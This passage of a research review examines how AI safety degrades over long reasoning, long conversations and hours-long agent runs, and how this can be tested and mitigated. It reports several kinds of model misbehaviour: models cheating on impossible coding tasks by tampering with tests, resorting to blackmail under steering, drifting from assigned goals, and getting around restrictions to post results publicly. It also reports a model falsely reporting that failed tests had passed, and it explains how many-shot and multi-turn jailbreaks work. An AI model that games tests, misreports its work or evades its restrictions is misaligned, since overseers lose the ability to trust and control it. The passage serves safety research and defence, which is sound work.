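With p at one in 10,000, this risk is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. It rises with length even if the model's state never becomes less safe, so the last row of the table above is not evidence that long reasoning makes the state less safe. Hiding the reasoning removes only part of this risk, because some models call programs while they reason. In Wu and colleagues' simulation of such calls, Phi-4-Reasoning resisted every attempt to trigger an unsafe call when it reasoned for 100 tokens, but only about 87% of attempts when it reasoned for 8,000.

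The subject of the reasoning matters too. As earlier sections explained, writing lets a model carry out longer computations, and in the tests where reasoning helped most, the model could use the extra tokens to work out what a stated rule required. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, the extra tokens were about a puzzle, so their results are compatible with Zaremba and colleagues'. A user who can't write the reasoning directly can still influence its subject, because the model reasons about whatever the prompt contains.

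Training also affects how much a model gains from reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested models that take both images and text, using images that an attacker had altered to produce a particular reply. The researchers added an instruction to ignore any text in the image, then measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the attacker's intended reply is less likely. The instruction raised the loss from 13.5 to 21.2 in a model that had trained on altered images, but in one that had not, the loss fell from 6.4 to 2.9, so the instruction seems to have made the attack easier. Another model gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers trained the part that processes images to resist such attacks. These experiments did not test refusals, but they support the plausible idea that reasoning cannot help a model follow a rule if the attack prevents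 it from understanding the input.

Training a model to reason about safety does not guarantee better decisions. Ri and colleagues tested six such methods on their four models, and none consistently reduced both compliance with harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. For example, one method reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with a difficult set of harmful requests from 87% to 31%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 45%.

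Current models are more robust, but the published results do not show that longer reasoning is the cause, because they compare different models rather than the same model with more or less reasoning. GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques and says in its safety overview of the model that the improvement extends to longer trajectories. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside test of resistance to hidden instructions.

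A model may reason for longer because something has already gone wrong, so a link between length and failure does not show that length causes failure. Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning helped on average when they requested it. But among runs at the same setting, where they did not choose the length, attacks were generally more successful in the longest 5% than in runs of median length. They describe these long runs as unproductive loops.

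### Do errors become more random as reasoning gets longer?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found the same contrast between requested and natural length when they studied how models fail. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. The researchers call variance divided by error "error-incoherence". In this invented example, the correct answer is 10:

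| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 10, half 16 | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Half 7, half 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models all made errors that were more random on questions that led to longer reasoning. These questions were also harder, which could have explained the result, so the researchers compared runs on the same question that had more reasoning than the median with those that had less. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but errors were substantially more random in the longer runs.

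By contrast, giving the models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning therefore does not necessarily make errors more random. A model's uncertainty may cause both the long runs and the varied answers.

Runs can also differ randomly from one another while each stays consistent within itself. Words chosen by chance early on could lead one run towards refusal and another towards compliance, and each run could then continue in the same direction. This would fit Ri and colleagues' finding that answers mostly agree once the first fifth of the reasoning is fixed.

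Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes mostly from science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and multiple-choice questions about safety. It does not show whether failures to refuse become more random as reasoning gets longer. Even if they do, randomness offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can try again. If a model complies with a harmful request in a random 10% of runs, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

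## What builds up in an agent that works for hours?

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling programs, such as a code editor or a web browser, and reading what they return. It may take hundreds of steps without a human message, whereas in a conversation a person writes every other message and can correct the model. When a command fails, the error message stays in the context and the model tries again.

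Suppose an agent gets a 200-token instruction to fix a bug and makes 40 failed attempts, each adding 1,500 tokens. The instruction is then about 0.3% of the context, and the rest is 60,000 tokens of failed work. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-OSS-20B, after 23 failures on a hard programming problem, wrote that it could not produce a solution and "might cheat" by calling a forbidden function that returned the answer.

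### A "desperate" direction in Claude

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for internal signs of such pressure in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write short stories about characters who felt it, then averaged the model's activations over those stories to get one vector. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) copied the design, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in total.

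They then gave the model coding tasks that it could not solve honestly. In one, described by the technology news site The Decoder, Claude had to add up a list of numbers within an unrealistic time limit. As its attempts failed, the activations moved steadily further along the "desperate" vector. Claude eventually identified a mathematical property that all the test lists shared and used it to write a shortcut that passed the tests but did not work for lists in general. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task.

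According to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the "desperate" vector made it cheat and resort to blackmail more often. Steering with the "calm" vector reduced both.

Anthropic saw similar rises without steering in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one run, the model needed a tool that returned no output, and it tried 847 times to get around the problem. The "frustrated" vector peaked during the first attempts, while "desperate" built up gradually and then fluctuated. The model also wrote "This is getting desperate" in a code comment. In another run, it tried to prove an inequality that was unprovable as stated. The "desperate" vector rose while the model was stuck, dropped when it settled for a trivial special case, and rose again when it briefly doubted that this would work.

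These are individual runs that Anthropic chose to describe. They show that the vector can rise over a long series of failures, but not how often it does or whether the rise changes what the model does next. Anthropic also reported the activations in standardised units, so we can't compare the size of the rise with a steering dose.

### The natural rise is much smaller than the steering

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues measured both on the same scale. They had Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B write stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data, in which the work went well or badly. They then subtracted the average activation for the good stories from the average for the bad ones to get a "going badly" direction. None of the stories involved cheating.

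They then gave Qwen coding tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by tampering with them. They compared 48 runs in which it cheated with 48 in which it did not, and measured the projection on the new direction as a percentage of the activation's length. Over the ten turns before cheating, the projection rose from about 3.8% to 6.1%. In the runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points over a matching period. After Qwen cheated, the projection fell to 0.8%, close to its level on tasks Qwen could solve.

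No particular level triggered cheating. In 73% of the honest runs, the projection at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

For the steering tests, the researchers added or subtracted the direction throughout a run. The table shows how often Qwen cheated on two tasks.

| Steering, as a share of the activation's length | Task on which it usually cheated | Task on which it sometimes cheated |
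|---|---|---|
| −50% | 0% | – |
| −37.5% | 10% | – |
| −25% | 39% | – |
| −12.5% | 83% | – |
| None | 97% | 41% |
| +12.5% | – | 75% |
| +25% | – | 87% |

The natural rise of 2.3 percentage points is about a tenth of the largest positive dose. We can roughly estimate its effect by assuming that steering adds to the log odds of cheating, as it did for personas in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments. On that assumption, the +12.5% dose added about 1.5 to the log odds, so 2.3% would add about 0.27 and raise cheating on the second task from 41% to 48%. The true effect may be larger, because Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered only one layer, which they think understates the role of the natural state.

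The strongest negative dose stopped the cheating because the model no longer registered that it had a problem. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed right after reading that the test had failed.

The other two models gave weaker results. In Gemma, the projection onto the direction also rose before cheating on the impossible coding tasks, and steering changed the cheating rate in both directions. But steering had no effect on a business task whose rules left unclear whether copying a competitor's file was allowed. In GPT-OSS, subtracting the direction reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase cheating. The projection was about as high when the model failed honestly as when it cheated, so a monitor could not have used it to tell the two apart.

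A short prompt can also move a model along this direction. When the researchers showed the models a failed test and one sentence stating how many times the fix had failed, the projection rose with the number of failures, up to about ten. It did not rise with the test's duration in seconds, another number in the same text. It would be useful to know whether a short prompt that reports ten failures makes a model cheat as often as ten real failures do.

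### An emotion or a description of the situation?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the "desperate" vector may track the model's situation, such as having few options left, and that this situation, rather than an emotion, leads to the cheating. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperate characters would pick up both. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives some evidence that these vectors reflect word associations. Averages of simple word vectors, which ignore context, identified which of 12 emotions a story depicted 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

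Peiris notes that adding the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat more without making its writing look desperate. Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, but the text was visibly agitated, with capitals and interruptions. This suggests that cheating can increase without a matching change in emotional tone. In the run with the impossible proof, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as Claude presented an incorrect proof, which Peiris considers odd if the vectors represent emotions. This argument is less convincing, because a person who wrongly believed they had found a proof would be satisfied too.

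Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split their "going badly" direction into a part that 53 emotion vectors could account for and a remainder. Subtracting the emotional part reduced cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting the remainder reduced it only to 70%. This does not refute Peiris, because the emotion vectors may themselves contain information about situations.

In tests of Claude Mythos Preview that Peiris cites, positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them. A monitor that checked only for desperation would miss destructive actions taken while positive emotion vectors are active.

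### Goal drift in a trading simulation

An agent's context also fills with its own past decisions, which may no longer fit its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied this in *Technical Report* (2025) with four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and each stock served only one of these goals.

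In one setting, news articles and emails pressed the agent towards the other goal for 30 steps, without ever instructing it to switch. The researchers calculated

drift = share of the budget spent on the right stocks without pressure − share spent on them under pressure.

If these shares are 80% and 60%, for example, the drift is 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

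This stronger wording was not enough when agents had to switch goals. In a second setting, the agents' real goal was to reduce emissions, but they first had to grow the fund by pursuing profit. They then had to notice when the fund was large enough, buy low-emission stocks and sell the others. Agents drifted more over the next ten steps when the profit phase had been longer. GPT-4o-mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. In general, agents failed to sell old stocks more often than they bought the wrong ones.

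To test possible causes of drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the original instruction explains little of it. In another test, they kept the user messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with meaningless strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which the researchers take as evidence that agents copy the patterns in their context.

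The second test shows that a corrupted history can stop an agent from working, but not that agents adopt a goal from their history. An agent that copied the strings could not use its trading tools, and this counted as the maximum drift. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

### Agents can inherit drift from a weaker model

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under direct pressure, all the newer models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps, but GPT-4o-mini did not. The researchers then had each newer model continue, for ten steps, one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, with the earlier actions in its context as if they were its own.

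In a second simulation, the agent ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. Its instructions were to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the most seriously ill first.

| Model | Trading, after taking over | Hospital triage, after taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted further | Some drift remained |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifted further | Little or no drift |
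| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but did not fully return to it | Little or no drift |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Little or no drift |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but did not fully return to it | Little or no drift |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovered | Little or no drift |
| GPT-5.1 | Recovered | Little or no drift |

In a harder version of the trading test, with a 32-step temporary goal before the switch, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

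The trading results partly reflect how Menon and colleagues measured drift. Their score is based on everything the fund holds, so when all the money is invested, it equals the share in the wrong stocks. Suppose a model takes over a fund with 60 of its 100 dollars in the wrong stocks and invests the next 100 dollars perfectly. Its score is still 60/200, or 0.3, unless it also sells the old stocks. In the harder version, most models invested new money correctly but kept the stocks they had inherited. They failed to follow the prompt, which told them to use the whole budget, but this is a milder failure than adopting the wrong goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse because they continued to make choices that increased the drift.

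Menon and colleagues think the triage results were better mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than trading, although the length of the runs or the models' own values might also explain the difference. Another possible reason is that patients leave the queue, so the effects of old decisions disappear, whereas stocks stay in a fund until someone sells them. An agent that drifts in this simulation puts the sickest patients first, so drifting from instructions is not always a change for the worse.

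One test used each model's own history instead of GPT-4o-mini's. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently carried on as before. Claude with reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore abandoned a pattern it had written itself, though it had not abandoned the one it took over from GPT-4o-mini. The two tests differ in other ways, but this result gives no sign that a model's own text influences it more than another model's does.

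### OpenAI's long-running model

These simulations last a few dozen steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works on its own for much longer and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff access to the model and monitored it. The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed, and the company paused access.

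In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the task's instructions said to submit them to a public website. It followed the task's instructions and, after about an hour, got around restrictions that should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up at that point.

OpenAI made several changes before it restored limited access:

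- It turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions, because its models had been worse at this in long runs. The trained model stayed aligned for longer.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole run instead of judging each action separately, and that can pause the work and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

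OpenAI then replayed a small number of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. This is encouraging, but the safeguards were built with these failures in mind, so the replay is little evidence of how well they would catch new kinds. OpenAI gave no failure rates. Its report is good evidence that short evaluations can miss important behaviour, but not that the model becomes more likely to misbehave the longer it works.

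### Changed state, forgotten instructions or more chances to fail?

Long runs would contain more failures even if nothing built up, because each step carries the same small risk and long runs have more steps. Persistence adds to this, since an agent that keeps trying will find options it would never reach if it gave up. OpenAI's examples fit this explanation well. Hard tasks also take longer, so the runs that last for hours may have been the most likely to go wrong from the start.

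Arike and colleagues found more drift when the phase before the switch had been longer, even though they always scored the same number of steps after it. More chances to drift therefore cannot explain the difference, and something in the longer history must have mattered.

An agent may lose its instructions during a long task, because many agent systems replace the older part of the context with a summary when it grows too long. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then some routine work, and finally a request that would break the rule. With the full history in context, no model broke the rule. After the history was summarised, they broke it 30% of the time. In a subset of five models, the violation rate was 0% when the summary still contained the rule and 38% when it did not.

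Chen also used GLM-5.1 to test whether context length caused the failures. The model never broke the rule with a full context of 5,900 tokens, but broke it 60% of the time after a summary that omitted the rule. Restoring the rule to the summary reduced this to 0%. A context of 5,900 tokens is short for an agent, so length could still matter in much longer runs. But the test shows that a failure after a long run need not involve an unusual internal state, because the summary is short and would produce the same behaviour if pasted into a new session.

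Instructions can also lose their influence while they are still in context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, but it always carried out required actions, such as including a status line in each reply. Self-conditioning probably explains the difference, because each reply with a status line gives the model another example to follow, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves nothing in the text to copy.

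OpenAI found that memory training helped, which also suggests that forgotten instructions are part of the problem. But forgetting does not explain everything, because several models in Menon and colleagues' trading tests recognised the right goal and still failed to act on it fully. In Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' experiments, Qwen still recognised at moderate steering doses that the tests were impossible, but steering changed how long it kept trying honest solutions before it cheated.

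Those experiments are the most direct evidence that a changed internal state contributes to the cheating, because the researchers measured the state before the cheating and then altered it. The natural rise was small, which suggests that the changed state is only part of the cause, at least along this one direction.

In much longer runs, length alone is a poor predictor of trouble. Runs can exceed 20 million tokens in Vending-Bench, a test in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that capable models make a profit in most runs, but that every model has some runs in which it has a "meltdown" and rarely recovers. These meltdowns show no clear connection with the context window filling up. The agents' failure to recover suggests that their errors stay in the context and keep affecting what they do next. If each step carried the same small risk,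 an agent should usually get back on track after a bad one.

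## How can states that appear only in long runs be tested for and prevented?

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 harmful requests at random from a large collection and sends each as a single message, and the model refuses them all. The developer can then be 95% confident that the model would comply with at most about one in 1,000 requests from that collection when they are sent this way. This bound doesn't apply to the same requests made at turn 50 of a conversation or after 200 examples of compliance, because the developer never sampled those contexts.

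Tests that use only short prompts can miss a large change in behavior. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests preceded by examples of an assistant complying. On one set of requests, 95% of the model's replies were appropriate with no examples and 96% with four, but only 56% with 48.

Safety can also decline over the course of a conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), three open models usually responded safely on the first turn, but the rate of safe responses fell to as low as 15% in later turns. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports that safety fell by over 40% when models with only single-turn safety training were tested over several turns.

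Some of these failures may simply come from repeated attempts. Sending the first message many times would reveal those failures, but not the ones that depend on the earlier text.

### Running the whole conversation

A tester can have the model hold a full-length conversation, usually with another model playing the user. *CompanionSafe* (2026) does this for companion chatbots. The simulated user has instructions to press for a particular kind of unsafe reply, while the chatbot receives only its character and the conversation so far. The benchmark generates 1,300 conversations at each length of one, three, five and seven turns. Comparing the failure rates shows how risk changes with length but doesn't explain the change, because a longer conversation also gives the simulated user more chances to apply pressure.

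Testing models in live conversations finds failures that fixed test conversations miss. According to *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), one published set of fixed conversations caused almost no failures in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models within a year of its release. Methods that interacted with the model while searching for failures had average success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% on three tasks. Because these methods search for failures, their success rates overstate how often ordinary users would encounter one.

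Tests that use full-length runs can easily miss rare failures because each run takes so long. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) used agent runs of up to 120 turns and roughly 80,000 tokens, which took about three hours each on a high-end processor. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 such runs, a tester would need about 3,000 runs, or 9,000 hours of processor time.

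Developers also have to choose between covering many situations and repeating each one. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated audit that ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, using real computer tools in an isolated environment. The model improved on essentially all the safety measures. But with two sessions per scenario, the audit had an 81% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 10% of a scenario's runs.

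Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the model's behaviour over several turns was similar to Opus 4.8's, though some replies about harm reduction were longer and more detailed than desirable. In a new multi-turn test on elections, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses. These comparisons show whether a new model is worse than an older one, but not how often either fails.

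### Starting from a recorded history

A cheaper method is to paste in a recorded conversation and test the model from there. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, did this with 57 real coding sessions that volunteers had donated, the longest with 2,484 user messages. They copied the context at some point in a session, added an unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language was, and discarded the copy after the answer. One question therefore could not influence the next. They also asked the question after meaningless filler of the same length and structure, and calculated

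drift gap = score after filler − score after the real session.

The score runs from 0 to 3, where 3 means the answer fully fits the usual assistant manner. After the filler, one model said it had no preferences, which scored 3. After the real session, it chose Python, which scored 0.

In a comparison of 23 models on one session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. In a later test of newer models, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6. The gap did not grow with length across the 57 sessions; it was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. It also depended on the scoring model, and the average gap was positive under some of the five scoring models but not others. The gap does not measure danger, because it can reflect a harmless preference, such as one for Python.

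Replay doesn't test whether a model would have reached the recorded history on its own. All 23 models read a session that Claude had written, so the comparison shows how they respond to a supplied transcript, not how they would drift in their own sessions. A replay can overstate the risk if the tested model would have ended the conversation or changed direction much earlier. With closed models, outside testers also can't include the hidden reasoning that would normally be in the context.

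Constructing the conversation history lets a tester change one thing at a time. *DailySafe* (2026) includes 60 pairs of conversations that differ in one earlier user message. In one pair, the user wants to park in a garage with a clearance of 2.10 metres, having said that the vehicle is 2.26 metres high in one version and 2.00 metres in the other. The final request and the assistant's earlier replies are the same in both versions. The table shows how often each model went along with the user's plan.

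| Model | Earlier message creates a risk | Earlier message removes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12% | 84% |

The edited message must have caused the differences between the columns. The test may still understate how safe the models are, because the fixed replies prevent a model from warning the user as soon as the danger appears. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored all the answers, including its own.

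### Steering instead of a long context

Steering takes even less compute because it needs no long context. A tester can push activations along a direction such as "desperate" and see what the model does, even if nobody has yet found a conversation that shifts them that way.

Steering can be unrealistically strong, as in the cheating experiments of the previous section, where it was much larger than the natural shift. It can also miss a problem, because it tests only the directions that someone thought of. When Ding and colleagues steered along one axis, the model did not recover the score it had lost after a long session, so that axis alone probably does not explain the change.

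The three methods work best together. Steering can identify directions that affect behaviour, and replay can measure how far real contexts move the model along them. Full-length runs are then needed to estimate how often the model moves that far without intervention.

### Activation capping

Once developers know which direction matters, they can limit how far the model moves along it. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which keeps a model from moving too far from its usual character:

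1. **Find the axis.** Calculate the Assistant Axis, described earlier, at each layer. Let v be this direction, scaled to length one.
2. **Set a threshold.** The researchers measured the projections of 912,000 answers, some in the usual character and some in other roles, and tried four percentiles as the threshold τ. The 25th worked best. It was close to the average for the model's ordinary answers.
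3. **Choose the layers.** The method needed several neighbouring layers to have a useful effect. The best choices were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.
4. **Clamp the activations.** At every token, in each chosen layer, replace the activation h with

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

Suppose v is (1, 0) and the threshold τ is 5. The activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3, so the clamp changes it to (5, 4). The activation (7, 4) has a projection of 7, which is above the threshold, so it stays the same. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum here. Ordinary steering would move both activations by the same amount.

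Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a harmful persona and then asked a harmful question. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts drew harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave a rate of about 26 to 35%. They used these same tests to choose the layers and threshold, so the effect on new prompts may be smaller.

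Those prompts were short. The evidence that capping helps in long conversations comes from the replayed case studies described earlier, in which researchers or other models played the user. Both capped models are open models that did no hidden reasoning. With a threshold near the average for ordinary answers, the clamp probably also changes many answers that were fine. The four benchmarks don't measure whether this makes the model worse at writing fiction. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives some reason to worry that it does, because it suggests that a model uses some of the same machinery to separate its assistant persona from role-play and to separate the assistant from a story.

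*Many Are My Names* also treats a similar axis only as a measuring scale, not as the single correct direction for the assistant persona. The clamp might not prevent harm that occurs while the model stays in its usual character. If the axis came to represent something else during a conversation, as the factuality direction did in Gemma, the clamp could hold the model in the wrong state.

Meek and colleagues tried capping on long agent runs. They gave Qwen3.5-27B coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, and collected 103 runs, 42 of which ended in a successful cheat. They found a "hacking" direction by comparing passages where the model planned to cheat with passages where it declined to. Here the cap sets a maximum:

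h − v × max(h · v − τ, 0).

In the runs the researchers inspected, the projection seemed to jump shortly before the model cheated, rather than stay high for long. A cap suits this pattern because it acts only on the peaks. Capping the projection reduced cheating significantly without a comparable loss in the model's abilities, and directions from the coding tasks also worked in other kinds of task. These results are better evidence about long runs than the persona tests, because the direction came from long runs, but they too cover only one open model.

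### Defences against many-shot jailbreaking

In the power law for many-shot jailbreaking, −log P = C/nᵅ + K, the 2024 fine-tuning experiments raised C, the starting point, but left the slope α about the same. With K = 0, the number of examples needed to bring −log P down to a level L is

n = (C/L)^(1/α).

In the earlier invented case (C = 8, α = 0.5 and L = 0.5), doubling C raised the number of examples from 256 to 1,024. Halving α instead would raise it to 65,536, so developers would gain far more from flattening the slope (α) than from raising the starting point (C).

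Anil and colleagues note that a shorter context window would be the simplest complete defence but would lose the benefits of long inputs. They had more success changing the prompt before the model reads it. In a test with 205 examples and requests involving deception, putting refusals before the prompt lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, while warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. They left open how much such warnings would reduce the model's usefulness.

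Ackerman and Panickssery later found that fine-tuning can flatten the slope. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate reply. Half of the attacks used made-up role markers instead of the real ones. They also tested a simpler defence that removes real role markers from user input, so an attacker has to invent substitutes. The table shows the share of appropriate replies after the longest attacks, which had 28 or 48 examples.

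| Test | No defence | Role markers removed | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, similar to training | 56% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 79% | 100% | 96% |
| Insults, similar to training | 4% | 27% | 100% |

Removing the markers may protect larger models less. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model could not make sense of the invented markers. In Anil and colleagues' experiments on Claude 2.0, different markers seemed to make the attack more effective.

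The fine-tuned model may still be vulnerable to longer attacks. Extrapolating from the first row's requests, Ackerman and Panickssery expected attacks to start working at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because they put the model's context limit at 8,192 tokens. But Llama-3.1-8B supports about 131,000 tokens, so an attacker could use a 32,000-token prompt.

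*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer defence that adds one fixed example of a harmful request and its refusal after the user's message. This cut the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate test on four models, the success rate stayed at about 4% or less for attacks with up to 256 examples. The defence also stopped all the tested attacks that escalated gradually over a conversation.

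The refusal's position mattered a great deal. On Llama, the attack still succeeded 58% of the time when the refusal came at the start of the context and 42.5% when it came in the middle. This fits Dai and Patel's finding that examples have the most effect immediately before the model replies. It also makes the defence easy to understand. The defence may be easy to attack too, since someone who knows the fixed example could tell the model to ignore it.

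Chen and colleagues explain their defence differently, arguing that reading harmful examples has the same effect as briefly training the model on them, and that the refusal acts as a training step in the opposite direction. Their derivation does not prove this, because they begin by defining the activation after the examples as the one such training would produce.

Their measurements are more informative. They plotted the activation at the last token of a harmful request in two dimensions chosen to separate short harmful prompts from short harmless ones. With one example of compliance in the context, the activation lay among the harmful prompts. It moved steadily towards the harmless prompts as they added examples, and lay among them with 16. In these two dimensions, the longer context moved the activation into a familiar region that was wrong for the request, much as in Bullwinkel and colleagues'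 escalating conversations.

### Carrying warnings forward

Capping and many-shot defences limit the influence of earlier text, but earlier warning signs still need to affect the model's responses. For example, a person may reveal an intention to hurt someone in one conversation and ask an ordinary-looking question in another. OpenAI introduced safety summaries for such cases in May 2026. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation.

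OpenAI tested its safety update on difficult cases spread across several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. The company gave no starting rates for these gains or for those within single conversations, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

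In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note could make ChatGPT suspicious of a harmless user in later conversations. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a related method that keeps a running record of risk during a session. It tracks how far the topic has drifted, what the user has disclosed and whether refusals are softening. One proposed measure of such a monitor is how quickly it detects a problem. In a long run, an alarm at turn 10 is much more useful than one at turn 50.

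### Can a model resist its context and still learn from it?

A defence that made a model ignore its context would remove the benefit of long contexts and could also make the model less safe. In the garage case, a model that ignored the earlier message would approve the plan whether or not the vehicle fitted.

Long histories also help agents. Ding and colleagues gave three models part of a real coding session and asked them for the next call to a program. All three filled in the details of the call more accurately when the history came from the same task than when it came from an unrelated session of the same length. The advantage nearly disappeared when the next step belonged to a different task. The researchers therefore attribute it to the file names, error messages and code in the history rather than to the drift in the models' manner.

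The same study tried to reverse the drift without deleting this information by inserting a 78-token exchange just before the next request. The exchange reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences. Scores returned almost to the maximum in nearly all models. Since many of the questions were about preferences, the reminder came close to giving the model the expected answers. On new tests of strict output formats, the reminder worked no better than an exchange of similar structure that did not mention the model's persona.

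Narrow defences can leave most learning from context intact. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuned model learned a new task from up to 64 examples as well as the original did, and it refused fewer harmless requests. However, when two models compared replies in long, harmless conversations, they chose the original's 52 to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18 to 23%. The researchers think more varied training conversations would reduce this difference.

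Steering was less successful. The experiments used many vectors, layers and strengths to reinforce the model's distinction between its own words and the user's. Every version either failed to stop the jailbreaks or also disrupted the model's normal use of its context.
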